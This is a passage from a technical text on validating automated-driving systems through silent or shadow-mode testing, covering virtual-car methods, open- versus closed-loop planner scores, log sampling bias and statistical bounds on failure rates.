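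The bound is an upper limit, so a system may do better. It doesn't show whether a particular system can recover from its own mistakes. A silent log can't show this either, because the driver controls the car and the system never faces the situations its mistakes would have caused. The bound also counts every difference from the driver as a mistake, even when the system's choice is just as good. It becomes useless for long trips. At the same error rate, eT² reaches 1,000 on a trip of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, so the bound only shows that the car can't be off the road for longer than the whole trip.

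Off-policy weighting is hard to apply to long sequences of actions. An analyst can use a recorded sequence as evidence of what the system would have done only if the operator took every action the system proposed, and has to multiply the probabilities of all those actions. If the operator takes the proposed action with a probability of 0.9 at each step, only about one 100-step sequence in 38,000 will match, and each match has to represent about 38,000 sequences. For most driving, the developer will have to model what would have happened after the driver did something other than what the system proposed.

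### VAAFO: a virtual car beside the real one

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed VAAFO to test a silent driving system on some of the consequences of its own decisions. Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, presents VAAFO as a way to collect data for assessing safety. He concludes that nobody could afford to prove an automated car's safety statistically by driving it on real roads before it was in mass use. Silent testing in customers' cars could supply many more kilometres of data without letting the new system control the cars.

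VAAFO works in five steps:

1. **Start a virtual car.** The software gives it the position and speed of the real car and lets the system under test drive it.
2. **Adjust its surroundings.** The real sensors measure where objects are in relation to the real car. Once the two cars separate, the software transforms the coordinates so that they describe the view from the virtual car.
3. **Restart it.** Each virtual car has a limited *lifetime*, after which the software discards it. A *birth cycle* sets how often a new one starts from the real car's current position.
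4. **Look for danger.** Triggers based on an index of criticality identify scenes in which the virtual car seems to be in danger.
5. **Save the scene.** A ring buffer, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest data, holds the recent past, so that the software can also save what led up to the trigger.

In the braking example, half a second after the driver brakes, the virtual car is a metre ahead of the real one and still travelling at 20 metres per second. The van is 21 metres from the real car, so the software places it 20 metres from the virtual one. The time to collision is now one second, and the system brakes. The virtual car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the van, showing that the system brakes too late, which the ordinary log did not show.

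The lifetime and birth cycle of the virtual cars are a compromise. The longer a virtual car runs, the further it may get from the real one, and the less useful the real car's surroundings are for working out what the virtual car would have met. If it runs too briefly, it may stop before a slow mistake leads to harm. Here the virtual crash comes about 1.9 seconds after the driver brakes. If each virtual car runs for three seconds and a new one starts every second, at least one will have started during the last second before the driver braked, and it will run long enough to crash.

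A virtual car that starts too late will seem safe. If it starts 0.6 seconds after the driver brakes, it is moving at about 15 metres per second and is 19 metres from the van. Under the same one-second rule, the system stops it just short of the van. The virtual car benefits from the gap the driver created, which is the problem VAAFO was meant to remove. Starting virtual cars more often solves this but takes more computing power, and the software must then prevent the results of late-starting cars from outweighing those of the car that crashed.

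In *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021), the software filters scenes by first comparing the path the system planned with the path the driver took. If they are far enough apart, another module checks, on the road or later, whether the difference came from a perception error, such as the sensors briefly losing a car. After this check, the software measures how dangerous the scene was and decides whether to save it.

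The published demonstrations are small. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) illustrates the method with two simulated cases and one from real driving, and concludes that it can find unknown unsafe scenarios while the car is on the road. Wang's web page *Verification and validation* reports that the researchers also used silent testing on software that detects lane markings, and demonstrated the method for whole driving systems in urban and highway scenarios. The three worked cases show that the method can run and can catch something, but not what share of dangerous proposals it would catch. To estimate that share, the researchers could put known faults, such as the half-second delay, into a driving system and count how many the triggers find.

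The method also raises false alarms, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the virtual car. Suppose the system would have moved into the next lane ahead of a lorry, but the real driver stayed in lane. The recorded lorry keeps its speed because no car moved in front of it, so it hits the virtual car from behind. A real lorry driver would probably have slowed down. Weber and colleagues say that someone has to exclude such scenes by hand, which is hard to do for a fleet of customers' cars.

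Recorded traffic can also make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the real driver slows down near a crossing, and a pedestrian who was about to step out sees this and waits for the car to pass. The virtual car drives through at full speed without hitting anyone. If the real car had done the same, the pedestrian might have misjudged its speed and walked out in front of it. No trigger saves a recording of this scene, because nothing dangerous happened.

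Transforming the surroundings also has limits. If the system starts to overtake, the virtual car might have a clear view of a road that a bus hides from the real car's sensors. Shifting coordinates works for a list of detected objects, but a system that steers directly from camera images would need images from a place where there was no camera. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) still lists realistic simulation of sensor data among the challenging open problems.

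A saved scene may also be of little use for testing another system. VAAFO keeps the scenes in which one version departed dangerously from the driver's actions, and a different version would depart in other places. Weber and colleagues therefore expect these scenes to be valid only for the system that was running when they were recorded. A developer who reruns only the old scenes after a major update will learn whether the old problems are gone, but not whether the new version has others.

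### Scores that reward copying the driver

Many developers avoid simulation and score a silent system by how closely its planned path matches the path the driver took, which requires only the log. But a system that predicts a human driver's path well can still drive badly.

The clearest evidence comes from nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues used it to test several *planners*, the parts of a driving system that choose the car's path. They scored each planner in two ways on 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score measured how well the planned path matched the human driver's over the next eight seconds, and the human's recorded driving determined the planner's inputs. For the closed-loop score, the planner drove a simulated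 car and was scored on staying on the road, avoiding at-fault collisions, making progress, driving comfortably and keeping to the speed limit.

In one version of the closed-loop test, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the other, a simple formula made them react. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | How it plans | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
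|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based method more than twenty years old, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every purely learned planner. Across the first six planners in the table, the correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reacting traffic is about −0.86. A developer choosing among those six by open-loop score would have picked PDM-Open, which drove far worse than PDM-Closed.

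In one scene, for example, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. It got a low open-loop score because its path was far from the human's. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane and scored well, but when it had to drive the simulated car, it made a small error, used the resulting motion as an input for its next prediction, and eventually left the road. Ross and Bagnell described the same compounding of errors.

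PDM-Hybrid shows that the two scores don't have to conflict, and adding it to the other six weakens the correlation to about −0.49. It also shows how little the open-loop score may have to do with driving. Dauner and colleagues made it by adding learned corrections to PDM-Closed's planned path beyond the first two seconds, but the simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds to steer the car. The corrections therefore raised the open-loop score from 44 to 84 without changing how the car drove or either closed-loop score.

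The car's own recent motion seems to be part of the problem. Dauner and colleagues added two seconds of the car's past movement to the inputs of a version of PDM-Open that had no map information. Its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. In a silent run, the recent motion comes from the human driver. If the driver has started to slow for a child at the roadside, a planner can match the next few seconds by continuing to slow, even if it hasn't detected the child. Once the planner is in control, no human driver will have started slowing before it does.

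Li and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on nuScenes, another collection of recorded driving. They trained a small neural network using only the car's speed, acceleration and direction, and a command such as "turn left". It had no camera images or information about other road users. Averaged over the next three seconds, its planned path was 0.35 metres from the human driver's. Two well-known systems that also used cameras, VAD and UniAD, were 0.37 and 0.46 metres away when their planners received data on the car's own motion. All three had collision rates between 0.33% and 0.37%.

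About 74% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. Even a rule that always went straight at the current speed stayed within 0.83 metres of the human driver's position on average. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its planning scores hardly changed, even though it could no longer detect anything. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its planned paths became absurd. Its planning relied much more on the human driver's speed than on the camera images.

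Li and colleagues also measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road, which doesn't depend on the human's path. The network without cameras did so in 2.9% of cases and UniAD in 1.6%, although the two had looked about equal on the older measures. A developer can also use this measure in a silent run to detect a plan that would soon take the car off the road, but not to find out what would happen if the car followed a hundred slightly wrong plans in a row.

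Both studies date from 2023, so their scores reflect the planners and measures of that time. Newer open-loop measures may predict driving better, and a developer can check this by comparing their scores with closed-loop results for a range of planners. Dauner and colleagues suggest scoring only about the first two seconds of the planned path instead of all eight, because the controller never acts on the later part. That would remove the 40 points that PDM-Hybrid gained without driving any better, but the car would still start each two-second stretch where the human driver had put it.

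The closed-loop scores come from a simulator, so they too are an imperfect measure of real driving. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula much like the one nuPlan uses for scoring, so part of its score of 92 may reflect a planner built to suit the test. Dauner and colleagues also ran all their experiments in that simulator. Their results are strong evidence that ranking planners by open-loop scores can put the wrong one first, but much weaker evidence that the closed-loop winner would be safe on a real road.

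### Simulating from the point of departure

Weber and colleagues propose a way to combine recordings with simulation, called *adaptive replay-to-sim*. It starts with recordings of everyone's movements at a place such as a junction, perhaps filmed by a drone. The system under test takes the place of one recorded car. While its path stays close to that car's, everyone else moves as recorded. When the two paths differ by more than a threshold, models of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians control the other road users, so they can react to what the system does.

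Using drone recordings has some advantages over VAAFO. The drone films road users whom a car's sensors would miss, and developers can test any number of driving systems on the same scene. They can also rerun the scene from a point before the departure with more aggressive traffic, or check whether an apparent crash was a false alarm. However, a drone's recording contains no sensor data from the car, so developers have to simulate that as well. Weber and colleagues also stress that the results depend heavily on the models of road users.

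Whether an action would have caused a collision can depend heavily on how other drivers would have reacted. Suppose the silent system would have changed lanes 20 metres in front of a car travelling 10 metres per second faster, and the driver behind reacts and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking to match the speed of the car in front uses 10 metres of the gap, and each second of reaction time uses another 10, so the cars collide if the driver behind takes more than one second to react.

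If the other car repeats its recorded movements, it never brakes and always hits the system's car, but if every simulated driver reacts instantly, there is never a collision. The developer could instead use a range of reaction times measured in real drivers. If avoiding the collision requires reacting within a second, and a fifth of drivers take longer, the simulation will show a collision in a fifth of its runs. That is a better answer than "crash" or "no crash", provided the reaction times come from drivers who didn't expect another car to cut in.

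nuPlan uses both of the extremes. For its reacting traffic, it applies the Intelligent Driver Model to other vehicles, with this formula for each one's acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s\* the distance it should keep. The developer chooses a, the acceleration limit, and δ, which sets how quickly the acceleration fades as the vehicle nears its target speed. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared and the vehicle is at its target speed. The formula gives −1, a gentle slowing, if the gap equals s\*, and −4, firm braking, if the gap is half that.

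A simulated driver of this kind never looks at a phone or speeds up to stop someone from merging. Dauner and colleagues call the resulting traffic unrealistically passive and the recorded traffic excessively aggressive, since recorded vehicles drive on as if the tested car weren't there. Running a scene with each kind of traffic gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on other people, but it doesn't give firm limits, because a real driver who accelerates to close the gap could cause a worse crash than a recorded one who keeps a steady speed.

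Replaying the human driver's own path is a useful check on the simulator. In nuPlan, the replayed path scored 94 out of 100 with recorded traffic and 80 with reacting traffic. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall from 100 to the simulator's controller, which sometimes drifts from the path. The further drop with reacting traffic probably arises because the human was responding to what other people really did, while the simulated traffic follows a formula and behaves differently. When real human driving scores 80, a developer shouldn't treat small differences between planners in the same test as strong evidence that one is better.

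Simulation can also pick up from the moment a safety driver takes control from an automated car (a *disengagement*). The system was driving until then, so its own actions led to the situation in which the driver stepped in. The log therefore contains a real example of the kind of trouble that can't be seen in ordinary silent testing, and simulation only has to fill in the last few seconds.

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that does this, combining real and virtual vehicles. When a safety driver takes over, the platform keeps the automated system running in parallel to assess whether it could have handled the scene. The aim is to identify unnecessary takeovers, which happen because safety drivers don't fully trust the system. This is sensible, but a developer who wants to show that a system is safe has an interest in finding that takeovers were unnecessary. The same simulation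 should run on every takeover, with the rules for counting a collision fixed beforehand. Otherwise the developer may dispute the model of road users only when they fail to get out of the way.

Checking the models is the hardest part. A developer can start simulations from recorded scenes, have the car repeat what the human driver did, and see whether the simulated road users behave as the real ones did. A model that fails this test isn't fit for use, but passing shows only that it can reproduce how people react to ordinary human driving. The developer also needs to know how people would react to actions the human driver avoided. If no driver in the recordings ever pulled out with such a small gap, the recordings can't show what other people would have done. This is the overlap problem again, and the remedy is to observe such actions somewhere safe. Weber and colleagues suggest recording from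 the air and the car at the same time, on public roads or a proving ground, so that researchers can check the aerial method.

The most convincing check comes when the system starts to drive. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo, which runs a self-driving taxi service, makes this check. Before deployment, Waymo measures performance using simulation and driving in the field, and treats the results as predictions. After deployment, it analyses how the cars performed and looks for gaps and hazards it had missed. If a developer used simulations to predict two minor collisions per million kilometres and the cars had six, it would have good reason to distrust its next prediction. This check comes too late to protect the first passengers, so it is safest to begin with only a few cars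 driving themselves.

### Tesla's shadow mode

Musk hoped to tell regulators that Tesla's software would avoid crashes. To support that claim, the company would need a simulation or some other model of what would have happened if the car had followed the software whenever it and the driver chose different actions.

Ullrich and colleagues describe a different use, in which shadow mode supplies training data. Tesla trains a neural network on an initial dataset and runs it silently in customers' cars. More than 200 triggers detect discrepancies in the network's estimates of where surrounding objects are and how they are moving. Tesla collects the scenes that set off a trigger, labels them automatically, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. After further tests, Tesla puts the new version back into shadow mode.

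Silent running works well for finding errors in what a network perceives. If the network estimates that a car ahead is 40 metres away, and measurements from closer range a second later show that it must have been 30, the estimate was wrong whatever either car did next. Tesla can therefore identify the error without knowing what would have happened if the network had been driving. It also needs many examples of rare mistakes, and customers' cars cover far more roads than a test fleet could.

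However, a collection of mistakes doesn't measure safety, because the triggers save only what someone designed them to detect. If the network and the check on it both miss a cyclist, and the driver steers around the cyclist smoothly, the scene may not set off a trigger. A fall in the number of saved scenes could mean that the network has improved, that the cars have been on easier roads, or that Tesla has changed a trigger.

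Ullrich and colleagues point out that moving from silent testing to actual operation requires a safety argument, and that Tesla gives no further information about its own. Outsiders can therefore describe how Tesla says it uses shadow mode, but can do little to check what the results imply about crashes. To check a claim that a software version would have prevented a certain number of crashes, they would need to know how far and on what roads it had run silently, how often it had disagreed with drivers, and how Tesla had worked out what would have happened if the software had acted. They would also need a count of the crashes the software would have caused, made in the same way as the count of those it would have prevented.

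Tesla could make such a claim easier to test without releasing every customer's journeys. Before switching on a new version, it could use the silent run to predict how often drivers would have to take over and cars would crash on particular kinds of road, and give those predictions to an independent body. That body could then compare them with what happened once the software was driving. A series of accurate predictions is less likely to be luck than a single one, and would give regulators a reason to take the next one seriously.

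## Checking which cases the log contains and how many are needed

A log supports claims only about the kinds of cases it contains, and the number of those cases limits how precise the claims can be. For example, if Tesla used a silent run to predict how often its cars would crash on snowy roads, the prediction would be unreliable unless the run had included enough driving on such roads.

Consider a driving system that fails once per million kilometres on dry roads and once per 10,000 kilometres in snow. A failure here means a proposal that would have caused a crash, and for now suppose that the developer can recognise every failure in the log. The developer plans to sell the system in a region where 10% of driving is on snow, and first runs it silently in some customers' cars. Here is how the region's driving might shrink on its way to the analysis:

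| Stage | Dry km | Snow km | Snow share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All driving in the region | 90,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10% |
| In cars with the silent system | 30,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.2% |
| Owner agreed to share data | 18,000,000 | 600,000 | 3.2% |
| Software could process the record | 16,200,000 | 300,000 | 1.8% |
| Recorder saved the scene | 11,000,000 | 110,000 | 1.0% |
| Developer could follow up the outcome | 9,900,000 | 100,000 | 1.0% |

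The final log covers 10 million kilometres and contains about 20 failures (10 on dry roads and 10 in snow), or 2 per million kilometres. In live use, with 10% of kilometres driven in snow, the system would fail about 11 times per million kilometres.

### How cases go missing

The first loss in the table comes from where and when people drive. Many people put off journeys when it snows, and customers who buy cars with the newest hardware may live mostly in mild climates. This loss leaves no gap in the log, because the cars recorded every journey they made, so the developer can detect it only by comparing the log with an outside count, such as the road agency's traffic figures matched to weather records. A hospital that runs a silent system only on weekdays can make the same comparison with its admissions register. To find out whether the missing conditions matter, the developer can pay some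 people to drive in them.

**Consent** did not change the share of snow in this example, because 60% of the kilometres remained in the log in both kinds of weather. A loss that affects all kinds of case equally only reduces precision. But owners who refuse may differ in other ways, perhaps by driving faster or more often at night. The developer knows how many people refused but has no recordings of their driving, so it has to compare the two groups on facts it holds for both, such as region, car model and insurance claims. It can also compare owners who agreed at once with those who agreed only after a reminder. If those who needed a reminder drive differently, those who never agreed may differ even more.

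Records that the software can't process are easier to spot, because the car logged the journey even though the scene is unusable. The developer should calculate the share of unusable records separately for each condition. In the table, it is 10% on dry roads and 50% in snow, perhaps because snow covers the cameras. People can then reconstruct a random sample of the unusable scenes by hand and check whether the system failed more often in them than in the usable ones. The developer should set any rules for excluding records before anyone sees the results. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of software that monitors an AI agent's output for fabricated content. The rules for excluding days from that run, such as a day when the host computer shut down, were fixed before anyone read the data.

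Most cars can't save everything their sensors detect, so an event has to **trigger the recording**. In the table, the recorder runs only above 40 kilometres per hour, and people drive more slowly in snow, so it can miss driving in snow. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that such a recorder has to decide immediately whether to keep a scene, has to trigger before the situation becomes critical, and should miss as few critical scenes as possible. Using several triggers can reduce the misses. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a design with four: a search for particular content, disagreement in shadow mode, unusual speed or turning, and a detector trained on normal driving that flags whatever looks different.

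A scene that sets off none of the triggers is still not saved, so the developer should also save some stretches of road at random. Suppose a cruder driving system runs silently for a million kilometres. Its triggers save 300 short scenes, which contain 12 failures. The recorder also saves a random 1% of the remaining distance, about 10,000 kilometres, in which reviewers find 2 failures. That suggests about 200 failures in the remaining distance, so the triggers caught 12 of roughly 212. An estimate from two events is rough, but it shows that the triggers miss most failures. The car should also keep a running count of kilometres by road type and weather, even when it saves no video. The count takes up almost no memory, and without it the developer could count the failures in snow but could not calculate their rate per kilometre.

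The last kind of loss occurs when nobody finds out what happened next. For example, if the driver turns off before reaching a parked lorry, there is no closer measurement to check the system's estimate of the lorry's distance against. If follow-up depends on what the system or the operator decided, this causes verification bias. The developer can look for the problem by comparing follow-up rates across kinds of case, and can test how much it matters by trying much harder to trace a random sample of the lost cases.

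### Reweighting for the conditions of use

The developer can correct for the shortage of snow by working out the failure rate in each condition and combining the rates in the proportions expected in live use:

Live failure rate = sum over conditions of (share in live use × failure rate in the log)

With the rates in the example, this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 failures per million kilometres. Weighting each logged kilometre by its condition's share in live use divided by that condition's share in the log has the same effect. A kilometre of snow gets a weight of 10%/1%, or 10, and a dry kilometre gets 90%/99%, or 0.91. The 10 failures in snow then count as 100 and the 10 on dry roads as 9, which makes 109 in 10 million kilometres.

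The corrected figure depends heavily on the 10 failures in snow. An average of between about 5 and 18 failures over that distance could easily produce 10 by chance, so the live rate could be from about 6 to 19 failures per million kilometres. The uncorrected figure of 2 has a range of only about 1.2 to 3.1. A reader who didn't know about the snow would probably make the mistake of trusting the uncorrected figure more because its range is narrower.

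If the log contains no snow, reweighting can't help, because there is no failure rate for snow to reweight and the weight would be 10% divided by zero. A program that skips the empty category and rescales the rest will report 1 failure per million kilometres, less than a tenth of the true figure. More dry driving would only make that figure look more certain. The developer has to collect data in snow, perhaps on a proving ground at first, or prevent the system from driving when it snows.

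Reweighting also assumes that the snow in the log resembles the snow in live use. If all 100,000 logged kilometres were on salted motorways, multiplying them by 10 won't show what happens on a mountain road. The developer could split snow into finer categories, but each would contain fewer kilometres and fewer failures. The categories could also miss the condition in which the system mainly fails, such as low sun, if nobody recorded the sun's position. The developer can test the weighting by leaving out a region, using the weighted data from the other regions to predict its failure rate, and comparing the prediction with the failures recorded there.

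Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that nobody could use a program's test results from one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was. Reweighting avoids this problem only for conditions that the developer can name, count and observe.

When a condition is known to be dangerous, the developer can deliberately collect a larger share of those cases than live use would contain. With a million kilometres of snow instead of 100,000, the log would contain about 100 snow failures, and the range for the live rate would narrow to about 9 to 13 per million kilometres. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to shorten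 road tests. They found that importance sampling was common in simulation, but found no published road test that used it. They doubt that it would be easy on the road, because many features of a route can affect a driving system, and features that coincided with failures in earlier tests may not have caused them. Snow is a simple case because a developer can estimate how much of it there will be in live use.

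### When the log contains no failures

A log with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. To see what it does show, let p be the chance of failure in each case and n the number of independent cases. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

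(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

Suppose a driving system runs silently through 100,000 junction crossings without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

The confidence level matters when comparing claims. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards from driving functions that behave dangerously without a technical fault. Betschinske and colleagues report that its worked example uses 67% confidence. At that level the bound is 1.1/n, so the same clean log seems to support a limit nearly three times as strict as it would at 95%.

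The bound of 3/n also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers detect only half, the chance of a detected failure in each case is p/2, and the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. In general, if they detect a share d of failures, the bound is 3/(d × n). The developer can estimate d by planting known failures among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Planted failures are probably easier to find than real ones, though, because somebody had to think of them.

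In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, the software raised no alarms for 26 days after its first day in shadow mode, but so short a run establishes little. If each day counts as one independent case, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 11% of days, so the software might still raise a false alarm every nine or ten days. The record also can't show whether the software missed any fabrications, since a program that never raised an alarm would have had the same record.

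On the first day, a rule meant to catch repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged a star-rating field. The developers fixed the rule and counted the 26 days from after the repair. They were right to exclude the earlier period, because the bound applies to a single, unchanged version.

A developer also can't respond to a failure by just running the test for longer. Suppose a plan requires a clean run long enough to exclude a certain failure rate at 95% confidence. A system with exactly that rate has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer decides after one failure to continue until the log would satisfy a plan that allowed one, the system's overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6%. A plan that allows one failure from the start is valid, but the bound then becomes 4.7/n, so the test has to be more than 50% longer. As an alternative, Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests, in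 which the developer checks the results continuously against limits set in advance. They warn that poorly chosen limits can let through more bad systems than the stated error rate suggests.

### When cases come in clusters

Crossings by the same driver aren't independent. Someone who commutes through the same junction twice a day supplies about 500 crossings a year but tests the system on only one junction. The system may fail there repeatedly if a hedge hides cyclists, or never fail if the view is clear. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, about ten content sources had the same problem because they shared the star-rating field that set off the false alarm. Without the repair, the problem would have come back every day.

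Statisticians measure this with an *intra-operator correlation*, written ρ. It is 0 if two cases from the same operator are no more alike than two from different operators, and 1 if an operator's cases always have the same result. If each operator supplies m cases, the usual correction divides the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 100,000 crossings come from 200 drivers with 500 each, and ρ is 0.01. The divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, so the log is equivalent to about 16,700 independent cases and the bound rises from 3 to 18 in 100,000. If the reviewers also detect only half of the failures, the bound rises to about 36 in 100,000. Even a correlation of 0.01 has a large effect because it applies to every pair of crossings by the same driver, and 500 crossings make nearly 125,000 pairs.

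Recruiting more drivers helps much more than recording the same drivers for longer:

| Drivers | Crossings each | Total crossings | Worth in independent cases | Bound per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 16,700 | 18 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,600 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50,300 | 6 |

With 200 drivers and a correlation of 0.01, however many crossings there are, they can't provide more information than 20,000 independent cases (200/0.01). So the bound can never fall below 15 in 100,000.

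The correction is approximate, and the developer can't estimate ρ from a log with no failures, because there is nothing to correlate. It could estimate ρ from a more common kind of error or from an earlier version of the system, and report how the bound changes for other plausible values. If ρ were 0.05, for example, the bound would be about 78 in 100,000. Crossings can also cluster by day as well as by driver, because those on the same day share the weather, and by batch of cars, because cars from the same batch may share a faulty camera.

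*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance of failing immediately after a failure as a separate unknown. The assessor states how confident they are that one failure makes the next more likely or less likely. This suits a system whose failures come in runs, such as one that loses track of its position and makes several bad proposals before it recovers.

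### A narrow range around a wrong figure

All these bounds apply to failures that the developer's scoring method can detect. They apply to harm only if the method correctly estimates what would have happened after each proposed action. More data would not have adjusted the chest-pain estimate for what the doctors had noticed.

The same thing can happen at junctions. Suppose the system would have caused 20 crashes per 100,000 crossings, but the simulation shows only 2 because it doesn't model how a pedestrian would have reacted to the car in the other 18.

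| Crossings | Crashes found | 95% range per 100,000 | True rate per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1.2 to 3.1 | 20 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 20 |

If the simulation finds only one crash in ten, more data makes the developer more certain of a figure that is ten times too low. The developer could multiply the result by 10 if it knew the detection rate, but planting failures would reveal that rate only if someone thought to plant ones that involve a pedestrian's reaction. If the simulation can't detect a certain kind of crash at all, d is zero for that kind, and 3/(d × n) gives no bound however long the run.

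The simulation can also overcount crashes. Recorded traffic can't react to the virtual car, so replaying more of it produces more false crashes. Once the statistical range is narrow, a developer would do better to spend money on checking the simulation than on more driving.

### How much testing very high reliability takes

Even a developer who scores every case correctly needs an enormous log to show that a very rare failure is rare enough. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing, if they had no other information about it. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

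t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 100,000 clean crossings, the developer should give only even odds that the next 100,000 will be clean, and a chance of about 1 in 11 that the next million will be.

The requirement usually quoted for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would have to watch a billion hours of perfect operation, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that the next billion hours will also be free of failure. There is reason to be this strict, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

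Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a developer could repair faults as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing the first six faults had reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. They saw the same pattern at lower levels of reliability.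 In testing one military control program, increasing the total running time nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

The best-known figures for cars come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

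Silent deployment could supply the miles for this calculation quickly. If 100,000 customers each drove 12,000 miles a year with the system running in the background, they would cover 275 million miles in about 12 weeks. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation is for cars that drive themselves, where deaths can be counted directly. In a silent run, the developer needs one model to determine whether there would have been a crash and another to predict how badly people would have been hurt.

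Updates reduce the advantage further. If the company releases a new version every month, each version covers only about 100 million miles. The bound for each is then 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate, even if the scoring is perfect and finds no deaths.

More common failures are much easier to rule out. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 4 million miles without an injury to rule out a rate that high. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least some useful cases, though probably not all. A silent run can therefore more easily show that a system wouldn't often cause minor crashes than that it would almost never kill anyone.

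### Using evidence from before the run

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road, and using that knowledge can shorten the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, imagine a company that wants to show its cars are at least as safe as human drivers and is already 90% confident, from its design work, that they are at least 100 times safer. The company would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million it would need without that prior knowledge.

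The saving comes from the company's starting odds. It begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe enough and needs 19 to 1, which is 95%. Zhao and colleagues make the most cautious assumption that fits the company's belief, which is that the cars are either exactly 100 times safer than human drivers or only just worse than them. Let p be the human death rate per mile and g the company's goal, one-hundredth of p. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about

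e^((p − g) × n)

The odds that the cars are safe enough have to grow from 9 to 1 (90% confidence) to 19 to 1 (95%), a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the company began with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds would have to grow by a factor of 171, and the test would take 476 million miles. That's longer than Kalra and Paddock's test, so an honest prior can also lengthen the test. Zhao and colleagues' 95% is the probability that the cars are safe enough, given the test and the earlier evidence, whereas Kalra and Paddock's 95% means that cars worse than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

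The 90% can't come from the silent log, because the company would then be counting the same evidence twice. A good record with earlier products is a weak basis for it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would give 90%. But a success here means a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and confirming one such success by driving would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

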